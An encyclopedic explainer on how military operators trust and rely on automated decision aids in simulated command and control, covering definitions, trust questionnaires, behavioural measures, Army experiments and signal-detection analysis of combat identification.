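# Operator trust in automated decision aids in simulated combat command and control

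## What is an automated decision aid in command and control, and what is trust in it?

Command and control (C2) means directing military forces by gathering information, making decisions, giving orders and monitoring how others carry them out. An automated decision aid is software that gives a person, the operator, information, an assessment or a recommendation for this work but leaves the decision to them. The operator may be a gunner, an air defence crew member tracking aircraft on a screen, or a battle manager assigning targets to distant units. Researchers have studied for decades how much operators trust these aids and whether they rely on them when they should. Most of what researchers know comes from simulated battles, because they can't run controlled experiments in real ones.

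Automated decision aids are older than the present interest in AI. *The Human Side of Automation* (Hawley, Mares and Giammanco, 2005) traces their use in air defence to the cost of missiles. Anti-aircraft guns could fire many shells at anything that threatened them, but a missile unit could fire only one or two missiles at each attacker, so someone had to choose which unit took which target. The US Army's Missile Minder, which followed the first computerised C2 systems of the late 1950s and 1960s, recommended which unit should engage which threat. In the early 1980s, the Patriot missile system moved part of that logic into the weapon itself.

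The best-known current example is Palantir's Maven Smart System, which combines data streams and intelligence for commanders and speeds up targeting. *More than 100K personnel use Maven Smart System* (Harper, 2026) reports that its users grew from about 50,000 in January 2026 to over 100,000 by September. A Pentagon official credited it with helping US forces strike 13,000 targets, or about 340 a day, in 38 days of Operation Epic Fury, the campaign against Iran. The Pentagon's AI chief said Maven has replaced "six, eight, ten" earlier systems, according to *Maven is becoming the Pentagon's everything app* (Croxton, 2026). Most experiments on trust before 2025 used far simpler aids, scripted to give right and wrong answers at a rate the experimenter fixed in advance.

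Nuclear command falls outside the subject, which is conventional combat.

### One decision, from sensor report to order

In a hypothetical but ordinary case, a drone sends back video of four vehicles under trees near a river crossing. An analyst in the command post has to notice them, compare the video with radio intercepts and the known positions of friendly units, and decide whether they are friendly, hostile or neutral, a step soldiers call combat identification. If the vehicles are hostile, the staff assesses how dangerous they are compared with the other targets on the list, and which units could hit them. An artillery battery is in range but low on ammunition, and a pair of helicopters is twenty minutes away. Each possible plan is called a course of action. The commander picks the battery, an order goes out, the guns fire, and the drone films the area again.

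Software can enter at any point along this chain. Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens (2000), in *A model for types and levels of human interaction with automation*, supplied the scheme that most of the field uses to say where. It has four stages:

1. **Acquiring information.** Software steers the drone's camera, or picks the vehicles out of the video.
2. **Analysing information.** Software combines the video with the intercepts and estimates that the vehicles are hostile.
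3. **Choosing an action.** Software ranks the vehicles against other targets and recommends the battery.
4. **Carrying it out.** Software transmits the fire order, or fires.

Designers can set the degree of automation separately at each stage. *Adaptive Automation for Human-Robot Teaming in Future Command and Control Systems* (Parasuraman, Barnes and Cosenzo, 2007) gives the example of THAAD, an American system for shooting down ballistic missiles. THAAD automates the first three stages heavily and the fourth very little, so a human controls the launch.

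The engineer Thomas Sheridan and William Verplank developed a ten-step scale for these degrees of automation. At the bottom, the computer offers no help. Further up, it offers a full set of options, then a few, then one. Higher still, it carries out its suggestion if the operator approves, or unless the operator vetoes it within a set time. At the top, it ignores the operator. Patriot's modes fall around the middle of the scale. Cummings, Mitchell and Sheridan, in *Human Supervisory Control Challenges in Network Centric Operations*, describe a semi-automatic mode in which the operator must approve a launch, and an automatic mode in which the operator has about 15 seconds to reject the computer's decision. They link the automatic mode to Patriot's shootdowns of friendly aircraft in 2003. Because the operator only barely keeps the decision in that mode, it is the most automated arrangement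 that can reasonably be called a decision aid.

### Information automation and decision automation

Researchers usually group the four stages into two types of automation. Information automation covers the first two stages, in which the aid gathers, sorts or displays data without telling the operator what to do. Decision automation covers the last two, which for a decision aid mostly means ranking or recommending actions.

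Parasuraman, Barnes and Cosenzo describe a simulated battlefield task, built by Rovira and colleagues in 2007, that illustrates the difference. The operator saw a map with enemy units, friendly battalions, artillery and a headquarters, and had to find the most dangerous enemy unit and choose a friendly unit to engage it. One version of the aid listed the possible pairings with facts such as the distance between the units. The other versions ranked all the pairings by priority, showed the best three, or showed only the best one. Operators using the plain list had to evaluate the pairings themselves. The other versions did this for them, so they could accept the result without looking at the distances.

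The paper therefore argues that designers can automate the first two stages to a very high level, but where lives are at stake, they should automate the choice only moderately unless the aid is perfectly reliable, which it rarely is.

The rule does not separate the two kinds cleanly. Any software that fuses data also filters it, and if the filter drops one of the four vehicles under the trees, nobody will consider that vehicle later. Cummings and colleagues report preliminary results from two versions of a missile-planning display, both of which counted as information aids. Military users found that the version with detailed data and little filtering gave them too much work. The more graphical version, in which a search algorithm had narrowed the possibilities, did not show them enough to understand the problem fully.

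### Trust and its neighbours

Writers have defined trust as an expectation, a willingness to be vulnerable, or the act of depending on someone. *Trust in automation* (Lee and See, 2004), a review that later work relies on heavily, defines it as the attitude that an agent, human or machine, will help a person reach a goal "in a situation characterized by uncertainty and vulnerability". *Trusted Partners* (Konaev, Huang and Chahal, 2021) defines trust in military teams more narrowly, as confidence in the reliability of a system's conclusions and in its ability to do its tasks. Lee and See's definition has an advantage for studying combat because it includes vulnerability. A person who loses nothing when the aid is wrong has little reason to trust it, which is a problem for studying trust in any simulation.

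Reliance is the behaviour of acting on the aid's output, whatever the operator feels about it. Lee and See describe trust as an attitude shaped by beliefs about the aid. That attitude shapes an intention to use the aid, and the intention leads to action if circumstances allow. Often they don't, as when a battle manager trusts the aid completely but ignores it because a query takes forty seconds and only twenty are available. Workload, self-confidence and the operator's grasp of the situation also affect reliance, so observers who infer trust directly from behaviour will often be wrong. For this reason, experimenters commonly measure trust with a questionnaire and reliance from a log of the operator's actions.

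An aid's reliability is the share of cases in which its output is correct, regardless of how much the operator trusts it. Calibration is the match between an operator's trust and what the aid can do. Lee and See call it overtrust when trust exceeds the aid's capabilities and distrust when it falls short of them.

A single reliability figure can hide large differences between conditions. Suppose an aid identifies 98 percent of vehicles correctly in open ground and 50 percent in towns, and five out of six vehicles are in open ground. Its overall reliability is 90 percent. An operator whose trust matches that average slightly undertrusts the aid in open ground and badly overtrusts it in towns. This operator lacks what Lee and See call functional specificity, which is trust that differs between the parts and modes of a system. They also describe resolution, which is how finely trust follows differences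 in capability. An operator with poor resolution trusts a very good aid and a mediocre one about equally.

### Four ways to go wrong

Misuse is relying on an aid when one should not. Often the operator has unknowingly broken an assumption behind the aid's design. For example, staff misuse a vehicle classifier trained on summer imagery if they keep using it unchecked after the first snow, even when its answers happen to be right.

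Disuse is failing to rely on an aid when one should. For example, an air defence crew might switch off a reliable threat-ranking tool after two false alarms, sort forty tracks by hand, and reach the dangerous one late.

Automation bias concerns how an operator responds to a particular piece of advice, or to its absence. *Trust and Calibration in AI-Mediated Decision Support Under Conditions of Risk* describes it as deferring to a system's output even when contrary evidence is available. For example, an operator might approve a strike because the aid labels the four vehicles hostile, even though a position report on the same screen places a friendly unit under the same trees. The term also covers missing something because the aid did not flag it, such as a fifth vehicle that drives out in plain view.

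Algorithm aversion is the rejection of automated advice that is correct, or at least better than the alternative. For example, an aid might recommend a battery that can fire on vehicles before they cross a river, but the commander sends helicopters because they dislike taking such advice from software, and the helicopters arrive too late. Such cases are hard to judge from outcomes alone, because an operator who overrules good advice for a sound reason, such as a report the software had not received, has made a reasonable decision even though it turned out badly.

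### What sets combat apart

Research on trust in automation developed largely around factories, ships and cockpits. Lee and See open with pilots who left an Airbus A320's autopilot engaged as it flew the plane into a crash, a cruise ship that drifted off course for 24 hours because its crew relied on a faulty navigation system, and paper-mill operators who rejected automated controllers. Combat differs from all of these settings in ways that directly affect trust.

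In combat, an enemy looks for ways to make a decision aid fail and exploits them, whereas a sensor in a paper mill fails through wear or bad luck. Konaev and colleagues call the military environment "inherently adversarial, uncertain, and lethal", and point to image classifiers that mistook a turtle for a gun after pixel changes invisible to the human eye. Their 2021 judgement that such systems were largely unready for operational use is dated now that Maven has spread, but their argument about deception does not depend on it. An aid's reliability is measured on past cases. Once the enemy learns which camouflage defeats the aid, it will use that camouflage more often, and an operator whose trust was well calibrated may be overtrusting within days, even though neither the software nor the operator has changed.

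The artillery staff also gets poor feedback. The mill operator sees the paper come out, but the artillery staff sees smoke and may then see nothing more because the drone is lost or the front has moved. If they strike, they may not learn what the vehicles were until days later, and if they hold fire, they may never learn. People who cannot check whether an aid was right still form impressions of it, probably from what they can observe, such as its speed or how often it agrees with them.

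Errors in combat command and control can kill people and can't be undone. A crew may strike its own troops or civilians, or it may hesitate and let an attacker through, and reducing one kind of error tends to increase the other. An operator may reasonably care more about one such error than about a hundred correct identifications, so the percentage of correct identifications can be a poor guide to how much trust an aid deserves.

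A volunteer in a laboratory can ignore the aid at will, but a soldier answers to a chain of command, in an institution that has bought the aid and wants it used. In March 2026, Harper reports, the deputy defense secretary directed leaders to make Maven a formal program of record, the Pentagon's term for one with an established place in its plans and budget. The department's 2026 strategy calls for an "AI-first" force. Neither document requires an operator to accept a given recommendation, but both make refusing less comfortable. *AI military targeting may move faster than humans can authenticate, critics warn* (Oliverio, 2026) covers a September 2026 congressional hearing at which Anna Mysyshyn, a Ukrainian researcher on AI governance, said that the human who makes the final decision often lacks the information, the time or the ability to challenge the system. "The approval button alone does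 not demonstrate the control," she said. This was testimony, not a measurement, but if she is right, many approvals in real command posts are very weak evidence of trust, because the operator would have approved whether or not they trusted the aid.

### Simulated battles and their limits

In *A Framework for Understanding Experiments*, a 2008 article from the US Army's test community, Kass sets four requirements for a sound military experiment. The participants must be able to use the new capability, the experimenter must be able to detect a change and isolate its cause, and the result must apply to real operations. Kass argues that no single experiment can satisfy all four, because the control that isolates a cause also removes the disorder of war.

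A microworld is a simplified computer simulation of a command task, and is one of the more controlled kinds of simulation. One participant at a screen can make dozens of decisions in an hour. The experimenter can give one group an aid that is right 80 percent of the time and another group one that is right 60 percent of the time, and hold everything else equal. This makes microworlds good for showing whether a feature of the aid changes trust or reliance. *The Use of Microworlds to Study Dynamic Decision Making* acknowledges that some loss of realism is unavoidable. Participants do not answer to a commander, for example, and their mistakes do not kill anyone.

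Military laboratories also run constructive simulations, in which the computer plays both sides. Researchers can repeat one battle many times to test whether a faster targeting process wins it, but they cannot study trust this way because no operator takes part.

In human-in-the-loop experiments, a military staff receives simulated sensor reports, decides in real time and commands simulated forces. This makes the decisions more realistic, but people vary, and Kass notes that they often play differently against a computer than against a human enemy. They also learn as they play. *A Hybrid Approach to Combat Simulation Experimentation* (Willis, Bayer and colleagues, 2023) reports that the US Army's Maneuver Battle Lab used to manage about ten recorded runs per condition. A 2012 trial of a weapon sight reached 52 runs, an average of 17 per condition, which was still short of the 30 that statisticians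 commonly want, and both sides kept adjusting their tactics during the trial. The laboratory now has soldiers work out their tactics in a few live runs, then scripts those tactics and repeats the battle by computer. This is a sensible way to learn whether a weapon helps, but it provides no more data on trust, because every repeat copies the same human choices.

In analytic war games, officers plan a campaign against a thinking opponent, and a neutral cell rules on each move. Any two campaigns differ in so many ways that researchers cannot attribute the outcome to the aid. Field experiments are the closest to real operations because they use real units, real terrain and working prototypes. However, they seldom allow more than a few trials, and they depend on the prototype working during each one.

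The US Air Force's DASH 2, a two-week event in Las Vegas in the summer of 2025, is an example of a staffed exercise with current AI. The Department of War's *Air Force Experiments With AI, Boosts Battle Management Speed, Accuracy* (2025) describes air battle managers working alongside industry teams and military software developers. Shephard Media's *US Air Force DASH 2 experiment compares AI and human judgement* reports initial results in which the machines produced recommendations in under ten seconds and generated 30 times more options than teams of humans alone. Both figures measure the software's output, not whether the battle managers trusted the options or chose well among them.

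## How is trust measured in a simulated battle?

Nearly all measures of trust in simulated battles are either questionnaires or logs of behaviour. At DASH 2, for example, researchers could have asked the battle managers whether they trusted the software, or watched what they did with its options. Some laboratories also record heart rate or pupil size, but these signals reflect arousal, which can come from stress as easily as from distrust. Ranes, Vogl and Atchley (2025) left them out of their trust measures for that reason in *The Relationship Between Trust, Control, and Automation Reliance in High-Demand Aviation Tasks*.

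### Asking the operator

The questionnaire researchers use most often came out of a US Air Force project. In *Foundations for an Empirically Determined Scale of Trust in Automated Systems*, Jian, Bisantz and colleagues (1998) objected that earlier questionnaires rested on each researcher's own theory of trust. They wanted to base theirs on how people use words about trust.

Jian and colleagues gathered 138 words from older questionnaires, dictionaries and thesauri. Seven graduate students of linguistics or English judged which words related to trust and supplied more in their own descriptions of it, which left 96 words. Next, 120 students rated how closely each word related to trust or to distrust, some with people in mind, some with automated systems and some with neither. Then 30 participants each compared the 30 strongest words in 435 pairs and rated how similar they were. Jian and colleagues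 based twelve statements on a cluster analysis, which groups words that people rate as similar. "Beware" formed a group of its own and became "I am wary of the system". Honesty, reliability, friendship and love, among others, went into "The system is reliable". Other items are "The system is deceptive", "I am confident in the system" and "The system is dependable". The operator rates each statement from 1 (not at all) to 7 (extremely).

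The participants in this process rated words and never operated a machine, and the 1998 report contains no test of the finished statements. Jian and colleagues called the scale "proposed" and described an experiment to validate it, in which researchers would make an aid worse and see whether ratings and use fell together. Many other researchers adopted the scale anyway, and it had over 1,400 citations by 2024.

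A total score can miss distrust. In the word ratings, trust and distrust correlated at about −0.95, so Jian and colleagues treated them as opposite ends of one scale. *Re-examining the Trust in Autonomy (TIA) Scale as Trust and Distrust Factors* (Wright, Fiore and colleagues, 2024) tested this on 503 completed questionnaires from six Army experiments, in which people worked with an autonomous agent to identify targets in a simulated environment. The items fell into two related groups, one for trust and one for distrust. With the distrust items reversed, the two correlated at only 0.56. An operator can apparently be both fairly confident in an aid and wary of it, and a single total doesn't distinguish this person from someone with no strong feelings. Some of the split may come from wording, since all five distrust items are negative statements. But in data from 20 people, the trust items tracked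 the number of errors participants thought the agent made in all four experimental conditions, while the distrust items did so in only one.

The scale has other weaknesses. Gutzwiller, Chiou and colleagues, in *Positive bias in the ‘Trust in Automated Systems Survey’?*, found that it biases answers toward the positive end. Experimenters also reword or drop items to suit their task, and *Systematic Review of the Use and Modification of the “Trust in Automated Systems Scale”* (2025) warns that such changes can easily undo a survey's validity. Tired participants may not read the items at all. Wright and colleagues discarded 101 of 604 questionnaires, some because people had ticked the same number twelve times, contradicted themselves or finished in under six seconds. Of these, 95 came from one experiment that gave the questionnaire up to 22 times, though stand-ins for absent participants had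 filled in some of the 95.

Trust ratings are hard to use for studying calibration because a rating of 5.5 out of 7 does not correspond to any particular level of reliability in an aid. Ratings may show that trust rose or fell, but not whether an operator trusts a 90 percent reliable aid too much.

### Watching what the operator does

The simplest behavioural measure is agreement, the share of cases in which the operator's final answer matches the aid's. It is also the easiest to misread, because the two can agree without the operator relying on the aid. If an operator and an aid each label vehicles as friendly or hostile, each is right 80 percent of the time, and their mistakes are unrelated, both will be right in 64 percent of cases and both wrong in 4 percent. They will therefore agree in 68 percent of cases even if the operator never sees the aid's answers. In practice, the same blurred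 images will fool both of them, which pushes the figure higher. Most of a 76 percent agreement rate would therefore occur without any reliance on the aid.

Operators can also agree with an aid for reasons other than the quality of its advice. In *A Process Model of Trust in Automation*, Zuniga, McCurry and Trafton concluded that participants in their experiment attended only to how often the alarm sounded and ignored how the automation behaved. They attributed this to a simple reward scheme and the lack of any explicit penalty for trusting the aid.

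With an alarm system, an agreement score also mixes two behaviours. Researchers call acting on an alarm "compliance", and many use "reliance" in a narrower sense than usual, to mean taking no action while the aid is silent. In *Trust and the Compliance–Reliance Paradigm*, a 2017 experiment, 88 people did a flight task with a signalling system that was right either 90 or 60 percent of the time and was prone to either false alarms or misses. The false-alarm rate changed how people responded to alarms but not how they responded to silence, a difference that a combined score would have obscured.

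Switching is a better measure, because the experimenter gets the operator's own answer first, then shows the advice, then asks again. In the example above, operator and aid disagree in 32 cases out of 100, and only those cases are informative. If the operator moves to the aid's answer in eight of them, agreement rises from 68 to 76 percent, and the switching rate is a quarter. (Whether those eight switches were wise depends on how good the aid is and what each kind of error costs.)

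Asking operators to answer before they see the aid's advice makes the task artificial, because in a command post the aid's label is usually on the screen from the start. Operators may defend their first answer because they have committed to it, or they may change it just because they looked again. An experimenter can estimate the effect of the second look by sometimes asking for a second answer without showing any advice. A good operator will also disagree with a good aid so seldom that the switching rate is based on only a handful of cases.

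Checking the raw data may be a more direct sign of doubt, but effort and workload may also affect how much operators check. An eye tracker can record how long an operator looks at the drone video behind the aid's label, or a log can record whether they opened it. Patton's (2023) doctoral dissertation, *The Influence of Trust, Self-Confidence and Task Difficulty on Automation Use*, found an average correlation of −0.31 between trust and visual monitoring, meaning that people who trusted more tended to look less. That average comes from three correlations, one of them based on six people. In a fourth case, 45 participants could seek extra information before deciding whether to accept the advice, and those who trusted more tended to check more (a correlation of +0.35). Patton suspects that effort matters, since glancing is easy and new information takes work to absorb. Operators may also stop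 checking because they are busy. Patton describes an experiment by Zhang and Yang (2017) in which people looked less at the automated task as their workload rose, while their trust ratings stayed the same.

Response time is the interval between the aid's output and the operator's action. An operator may approve advice quickly because they trust the aid, but equally because the case is easy, a deadline is close, or they had already reached the same answer. A slow approval may only reflect an interruption, such as someone talking on the radio. Response time is therefore a weak measure of trust unless the experimenter knows what else the operator was doing and how long the same case takes without an aid.

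### Do ratings and behaviour agree?

Operators' ratings of their trust in automation correlate weakly with their actual use of it, at least when researchers compare one person with another. Patton collected these correlations from the published literature and found a weighted average of 0.15, which means that differences in rated trust account for about 2 percent of the differences in use. The individual correlations ranged from −0.23 to 0.71, and the highest came from an experiment with six participants.

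Trust questionnaires are better for comparing aids than for comparing operators. *The relationship of trust and dependence* (Patton and Wickens, 2024), the published version of this review, also examined experiments that varied the aid's reliability. Trust ratings and use of the aid both rose with reliability, but ratings rose twice as fast. A questionnaire can therefore help show which of two aids operators prefer, although it exaggerates how differently they will use them. It is a poor way to identify operators who will rely too heavily on an aid.

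Ranes and colleagues at the US Army Aeromedical Research Laboratory tested the link on 17 military aviators, who averaged about 2,200 flight hours. Each completed four trials of roughly five minutes, with four tasks on one screen: tracking a target with a joystick, managing resources, handling communications and monitoring the aircraft's systems. Scripted automation could take over any of these tasks, with a nominal reliability of 70 percent in two trials and 90 percent in the other two. The aviators could switch it on unprompted, which the researchers called delegation, or accept a prompt that appeared when their performance dropped, which they called compliance. Reliance was the share of time the automation was on. This automation does the work itself, which makes it closer to an autopilot than to a decision aid, so the results apply to C2 only by analogy.

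Before the trials, the aviators answered six questions about their general readiness to trust automation, and after each trial they filled in the Jian scale. General readiness predicted the Jian ratings (p = .047, where p is the chance of a result at least this strong if there were no real link). Neither questionnaire predicted what the aviators did. Every p-value for reliance was above .48, and the Jian ratings had p-values of .99 for delegation and .39 for compliance.

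The task and the workload were much better predictors of when aviators used the automation. Aviators delegated resource management in 59 of 68 trials and tracking in 51, but communications in only 25 and system monitoring in 24. Their workload ratings averaged 20.8 when they accepted a prompt and 15.9 when they did not. Scores were 1.06 points higher for every additional 10 percent of automation use, but the aviators did not report a lower workload. They also did not use the automation more when it was 90 percent reliable. Ranes and colleagues suggest that both reliability levels seemed good enough.

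Patton's study had 17 participants, too few to distinguish a weak link between questionnaire answers and reliance from no link. With that sample size, a simple correlation has to reach about 0.48 to pass the usual significance test, which is three times Patton's average. The study does make a very strong link unlikely, and a commander would need one that strong to predict reliance from a questionnaire.

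Angela Fike, Tian Wang and Masooda Bashir looked for the same gap between reported trust and reliance in research on newer AI. Their 2026 review, *Trust and Calibration in AI-Mediated Decision Support Under Conditions of Risk*, covers six studies, none of them military, on topics including health care and the general use of ChatGPT. They conclude that when people report less trust after errors, their reliance does not consistently fall to match. Only one of the six studies, by Klingbeil and colleagues (2024), both introduced AI errors and measured what participants did next. Trust ratings fell modestly in that experiment, and reliance fell by less. Fahnenstich and colleagues varied the risk rather than the errors, and the other four studies did not measure changes in reliance directly. The review therefore provides one clear case of the gap, which is not enough to establish a pattern. None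 of the six studies tested calibration formally, as meteorologists do when they check whether it rains on 70 percent of the days for which they forecast a 70 percent chance.

### When a large difference in reliability barely shows

Ratings may also stay the same when the aid changes. In *Designing a Trust Manipulation for Unmanned Aerial Systems*, a 2021 report from the same Army laboratory, Wilson, Long and colleagues wanted a reliable way to raise and lower trust, so that later experiments could test what else affects it. They recruited 22 Army unmanned-aircraft operators. Each spent an hour controlling the camera of a simulated Gray Eagle and searching for a high-value target in a crowded civilian area. Meanwhile, a scripted aid gave the locations of supposed enemy armoured personnel carriers, and the operator had to confirm or deny each one. The aid had 90 percent accuracy and 10 percent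 false alarms for eleven operators, and 70 percent accuracy and 30 percent false alarms for the other eleven.

Earlier experiments had led the researchers to expect a large difference in trust between the groups, one standard deviation, but they found less than 0.2. The groups did not differ significantly on the Jian scale (p = .77) or a second trust questionnaire (p = .82), but they did on two individual questions. Operators with the better aid agreed more that it analysed problems consistently, by 0.91 points, and that they believed the system over themselves when uncertain, by 1.36 points. The operators may well have noticed the difference in quality, though anyone who tests enough individual questions will find a few that differ by chance.

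It isn't clear why the overall difference was so small. The researchers planned for 34 participants but had to stop at 22 because of the pandemic. With eleven in each group, an observed difference of 0.2 is compatible with a true difference between about −0.6 and 1.0, so the expected effect may have been present. The operators may also have had little need to trust the alerts, since they had to check each one with the camera anyway and a false alarm led only to an unneeded check.

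Wilson and colleagues then examined fatigue. The participants were on a course for non-commissioned officers that had begun the day with physical training at about 5:30 a.m., and most reached the laboratory at about 6 p.m. Among those who felt most tired after the mission, trust in the accurate aid exceeded trust in the inaccurate one by 5.02 points, compared with 1.38 points in the middle group and 0.41 in the least tired. The researchers argue that supervising an aid adds to the workload, so tired people with no effort to spare become less tolerant of one that fails.

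That is plausible, but these data are weak evidence for it. Dividing 22 people by three levels of fatigue and two aids leaves fewer than four per group on average. The fatigue score used three of the five items on the original questionnaire, and the operators answered them after the mission, when a bad aid might itself have tired them. The researchers also recorded clicks on the aid's suggested targets, which could have shown whether the two groups behaved differently, but they published no results from those records.

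### What a sound experiment should record

For every vehicle, track or recommendation, the experimenter should log the true answer, the aid's answer, the operator's final answer, the time taken and whether the operator checked the raw data. The experimenter can then count how often the operator followed the aid when it was right and when it was wrong, and can separate responses to alarms from responses when the aid raised no alarm. The log should also include the operator's answer before seeing any advice. If asking for that answer would distort the task, a control group working without the aid can provide the baseline rate of agreement.

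The experimenter should collect trust ratings alongside this log, keeping the scale's original wording and scoring trust and distrust separately. The questionnaire should be repeated often enough to catch a change in trust, but not so often that operators stop reading it. To help measure calibration, the experimenter can also ask operators how many of the aid's next 100 outputs will be correct. An operator who answers 95 about an aid that gets 70 right overestimates it by 25 points. Asking separately about open ground and towns can identify operators whose estimates are accurate on average but too high for one terrain and too low for the other.

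Operators should also rate their confidence in their own ability. In one of Patton's experiments, participants had to detect hostile ships and could choose whether to use an automated aid. They used it more when their trust in it was high relative to their confidence in themselves, so researchers need both ratings. Researchers should also measure workload, and they should measure fatigue both before and after the mission.

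Researchers should publish the averages, the spread and the correlation between trust and use, even when that correlation is close to zero. Patton had to leave out of the review many papers that measured both trust and use but did not report the figures needed to compare them.

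## When should an operator follow the aid's advice?

An experimenter can record whether an operator followed an aid's advice, but judging whether the operator was right to do so requires a standard for what the operator should have done. Some errors are far worse than others, so counting correct answers isn't enough. Combat identification is a good case for working out the standard, since the operator can only shoot or hold fire and the simplest aids have only two outputs.

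### What silence means

*The Effects of Degraded Vision and Automatic Combat Identification Reliability* (Kogler, 2003) describes an aid of this kind that the US Army was developing for infantry. A laser on the soldier's rifle sends a coded query to whoever it points at, and a transponder on a friendly soldier's helmet answers by radio. The shooter then gets the message "friend" or, if no valid answer comes back, "unknown". The aid does not recommend whether to shoot.

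A transponder reply is close to proof that the target is a friend, as long as the enemy can't fake the signal. No reply is much weaker evidence of an enemy, because civilians don't carry transponders either, a friend's transponder may have a flat battery or a broken antenna, and an ally may not have one at all. An earlier Army estimate put the hardware's reliability near 99 percent, but Kogler warned that reliability in real operations is often much lower.

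Suppose that half of the contacts a soldier meets are hostile and the rest are friends, that hostiles never reply, and that 20 percent of friends fail to reply. Out of 100 contacts, 50 are silent enemies, 40 are friends who reply and 10 are friends who don't. The chance that a silent contact is hostile is therefore

0.5 / (0.5 + 0.1) = 0.83

Whether 0.83 is enough depends on the stakes. Let V be the value of hitting an enemy and C the cost of hitting a friend, and let holding fire score zero. If p is the chance that the contact is hostile, a shot is worth pV − (1 − p)C on average, which is above zero only when

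p > C / (V + C)

If hitting a friend is twice as bad as hitting an enemy is good (C = 2V), the threshold is 0.67, and the soldier should fire when a target doesn't reply. If it is ten times as bad (C = 10V), the threshold is 0.91, and the soldier should hold fire. Firing would then be justified only if fewer than 10 percent of friends failed to reply.

This calculation is mainly useful to researchers, who can set p, C and V in a simulation and so know what a well-informed operator would do. Soldiers at a checkpoint don't do it, and rules of engagement, the orders that govern when troops may fire, can forbid a shot that the calculation would allow.

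Whether to follow the aid's advice also depends heavily on who is in the area, as a few variations on the example show. The third row assumes that hitting a civilian is as bad as hitting a friend.

| Contacts | Friends who fail to reply | Chance that silence means hostile | Fire if C = 2V? | Fire if C = 10V? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% hostile, 50% friends | 20% | 0.83 | Yes | No |
| 50% hostile, 50% friends | 5% | 0.95 | Yes | Yes |
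| 50% hostile, 30% friends, 20% civilians | 20% | 0.66 | No | No |
| 10% hostile, 90% friends | 20% | 0.36 | No | No |

The device is identical in the first, third and fourth rows. In the fourth, a silent contact is more likely to be a friend than an enemy because there are so many friends.

The weakest assumption here is that holding fire scores zero. *Representing the Human Decision Maker in Combat Identification* lists some consequences of failing to identify an enemy, including enemy forces manoeuvring freely and operations having to pause. If letting an enemy go scores −M, the threshold falls to C / (V + M + C). With C = 10V and M = 5V, the threshold is 0.63, and the soldier who was right to hold fire under the earlier scoring should now shoot.

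### Same belief, different reliance

At both C = 2V and C = 10V, the soldier correctly believes that silence means an enemy five times out of six. A trust questionnaire could well give the same score both times, yet acting on the silence is right at C = 2V and wrong at C = 10V. So when an experimenter raises the stakes and reliance falls, the fall alone is not evidence that trust has fallen too.

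Correct reliance also depends on what else the soldier knows. Odds make this easier to follow. Before any evidence comes in, the odds of an enemy are 1 to 1. Silence is five times as likely from an enemy as from a friend, so it moves the odds to 5 to 1, which is the 0.83 from before. Now suppose the soldier makes out what looks like a friendly uniform, and gets that impression from 80 percent of friends and 20 percent of enemies. This divides the odds by four, to 1.25 to 1, or a chance of 0.56, and the soldier should hold fire even at C = 2V. At dusk the uniform is a blur and tells the soldier nothing, so the odds stay at 5 to 1. (The sum assumes that the eyes and the aid don't tend to fail on the same people.)

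Kogler's experiment was close to this situation. Twelve military police soldiers fired live ammunition at pop-up targets 75 to 200 metres away, whose camouflage pattern marked them as friend or enemy. The soldiers wore goggles that let through 75, 10 or 2 percent of the light. Each run had ten enemies and five friends, and the soldiers had either no aid, a scripted aid that recognised every friend, or one that recognised three of the five. Kogler told them before each run which of these conditions applied. The imperfect aid gave "unknown" for all ten enemies and for the two friends it failed to recognise, so "unknown" meant an enemy in 10 cases out of 12, or 0.83 again.

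The soldiers said afterwards that they had relied mostly on their eyes through the clear goggles and mostly on the aid through the darkest ones. They were right to rely more on the aid when they could see less. With no aid and the darkest goggles, they fired on 3.4 of the five friends on average. With the perfect aid, they fired on none in 180 presentations of a friend. The imperfect aid protected friends about as well as the perfect one in good light, but significantly less well through the two darker pairs of goggles.

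Kogler links those shootings to misuse of automation, but it isn't clear that they were misuse. The soldiers had orders to shoot all threats on sight and to minimise shots at friends and non-combatants, but they weren't told how many missed enemies one dead friend was worth. A soldier who could see nothing and fired on every "unknown" would hit some friends. That would be correct if a dead friend counted as much as two missed enemies (C = 2V), but it would be serious over-reliance on the aid if a dead friend counted as much as ten (C = 10V).

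### Sensitivity and response bias

An operator can shoot fewer friends by getting better at telling them from enemies, or just by shooting less. Signal detection theory, a statistical method for analysing yes-or-no judgements, separates the two. It starts from the hit rate H, here the share of enemies that the operator shoots at, and the false-alarm rate F, the share of friends that the operator shoots at. (These are the operator's false alarms, not the aid's.) Bryant and Smith (2011), in *Comparison of Identify-Friend-Foe and Blue-Force Tracking Decision Support for Combat Identification*, give the standard formulas:

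Sensitivity: d′ = z(H) − z(F)

Response bias: c = −0.5 × [z(H) + z(F)]

The function z converts a rate into a number of standard deviations from the middle of a bell curve, so 50 percent becomes 0, 90 percent becomes 1.28 and 10 percent becomes −1.28. A d′ of zero means that the operator cannot tell friend from enemy. The operator leans towards shooting when c is negative and towards holding fire when it is positive. Bryant and Smith describe a positive c as a tendency to shoot, which does not fit the formula they print.

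A soldier who shoots at 90 percent of enemies and 10 percent of friends has a d′ of 2.56 and a c of zero. With about the same sensitivity, a soldier more willing to shoot might fire at 98 percent of enemies and 28 percent of friends, and a more cautious one at 72 percent of enemies and 2 percent of friends. Which of the three does best depends on C and V.

The threshold calculation carries over directly. If impressions of friends and of enemies both follow bell curves of the same width, the best response bias is

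c = ln(odds of a friend × C/V) / d′

where the odds are those that hold before the operator looks at the contact. For the soldier with a d′ of 2.56, at C = 2V and with no aid, the best c is 0.27, a slight reluctance to shoot. If the aid is silent and half of all friends fail to reply, the best c drops to zero. If only 20 percent fail to reply, it drops to −0.36. A good aid should thus move the operator's bias further than a poor one, and the size of the move is a measure of reliance. An operator whose bias shifts more than it should is over-relying on the silence, and one whose bias hardly shifts is under-relying on it.

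By this measure, aids can help a great deal. In Bryant and Smith's first experiment, 24 volunteers guarded a checkpoint in a modified computer game with no aid, with a rifle-mounted light that turned blue for friends, or with a handheld map of friendly positions. Both aids raised hits and lowered false alarms, so sensitivity improved. The volunteers were research staff and students, and those in earlier pilot studies had worried so much about shooting friends that they held back. The researchers therefore told the new volunteers that the enemy fighters were going to attack an orphanage. In the calculation, this made letting an enemy pass a more serious error, so the volunteers were right to shoot more readily.

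### Telling operators how reliable the aid is

The best response bias depends on how often friends fail to reply, which an operator may not know. In a 2009 experiment with a simulated version of the rifle-mounted aid, Lu Wang, Greg Jamieson and Justin Hollands tested whether telling people this rate would help. They varied the aid's reliability and whether participants knew it. They set the share of enemies and the payoffs in advance, so they could calculate the best response bias for each condition and compare it with what participants did. Bryant (2009) summarises the experiment in *Combat Identification (15au)* as part of a Canadian research project on friendly fire.

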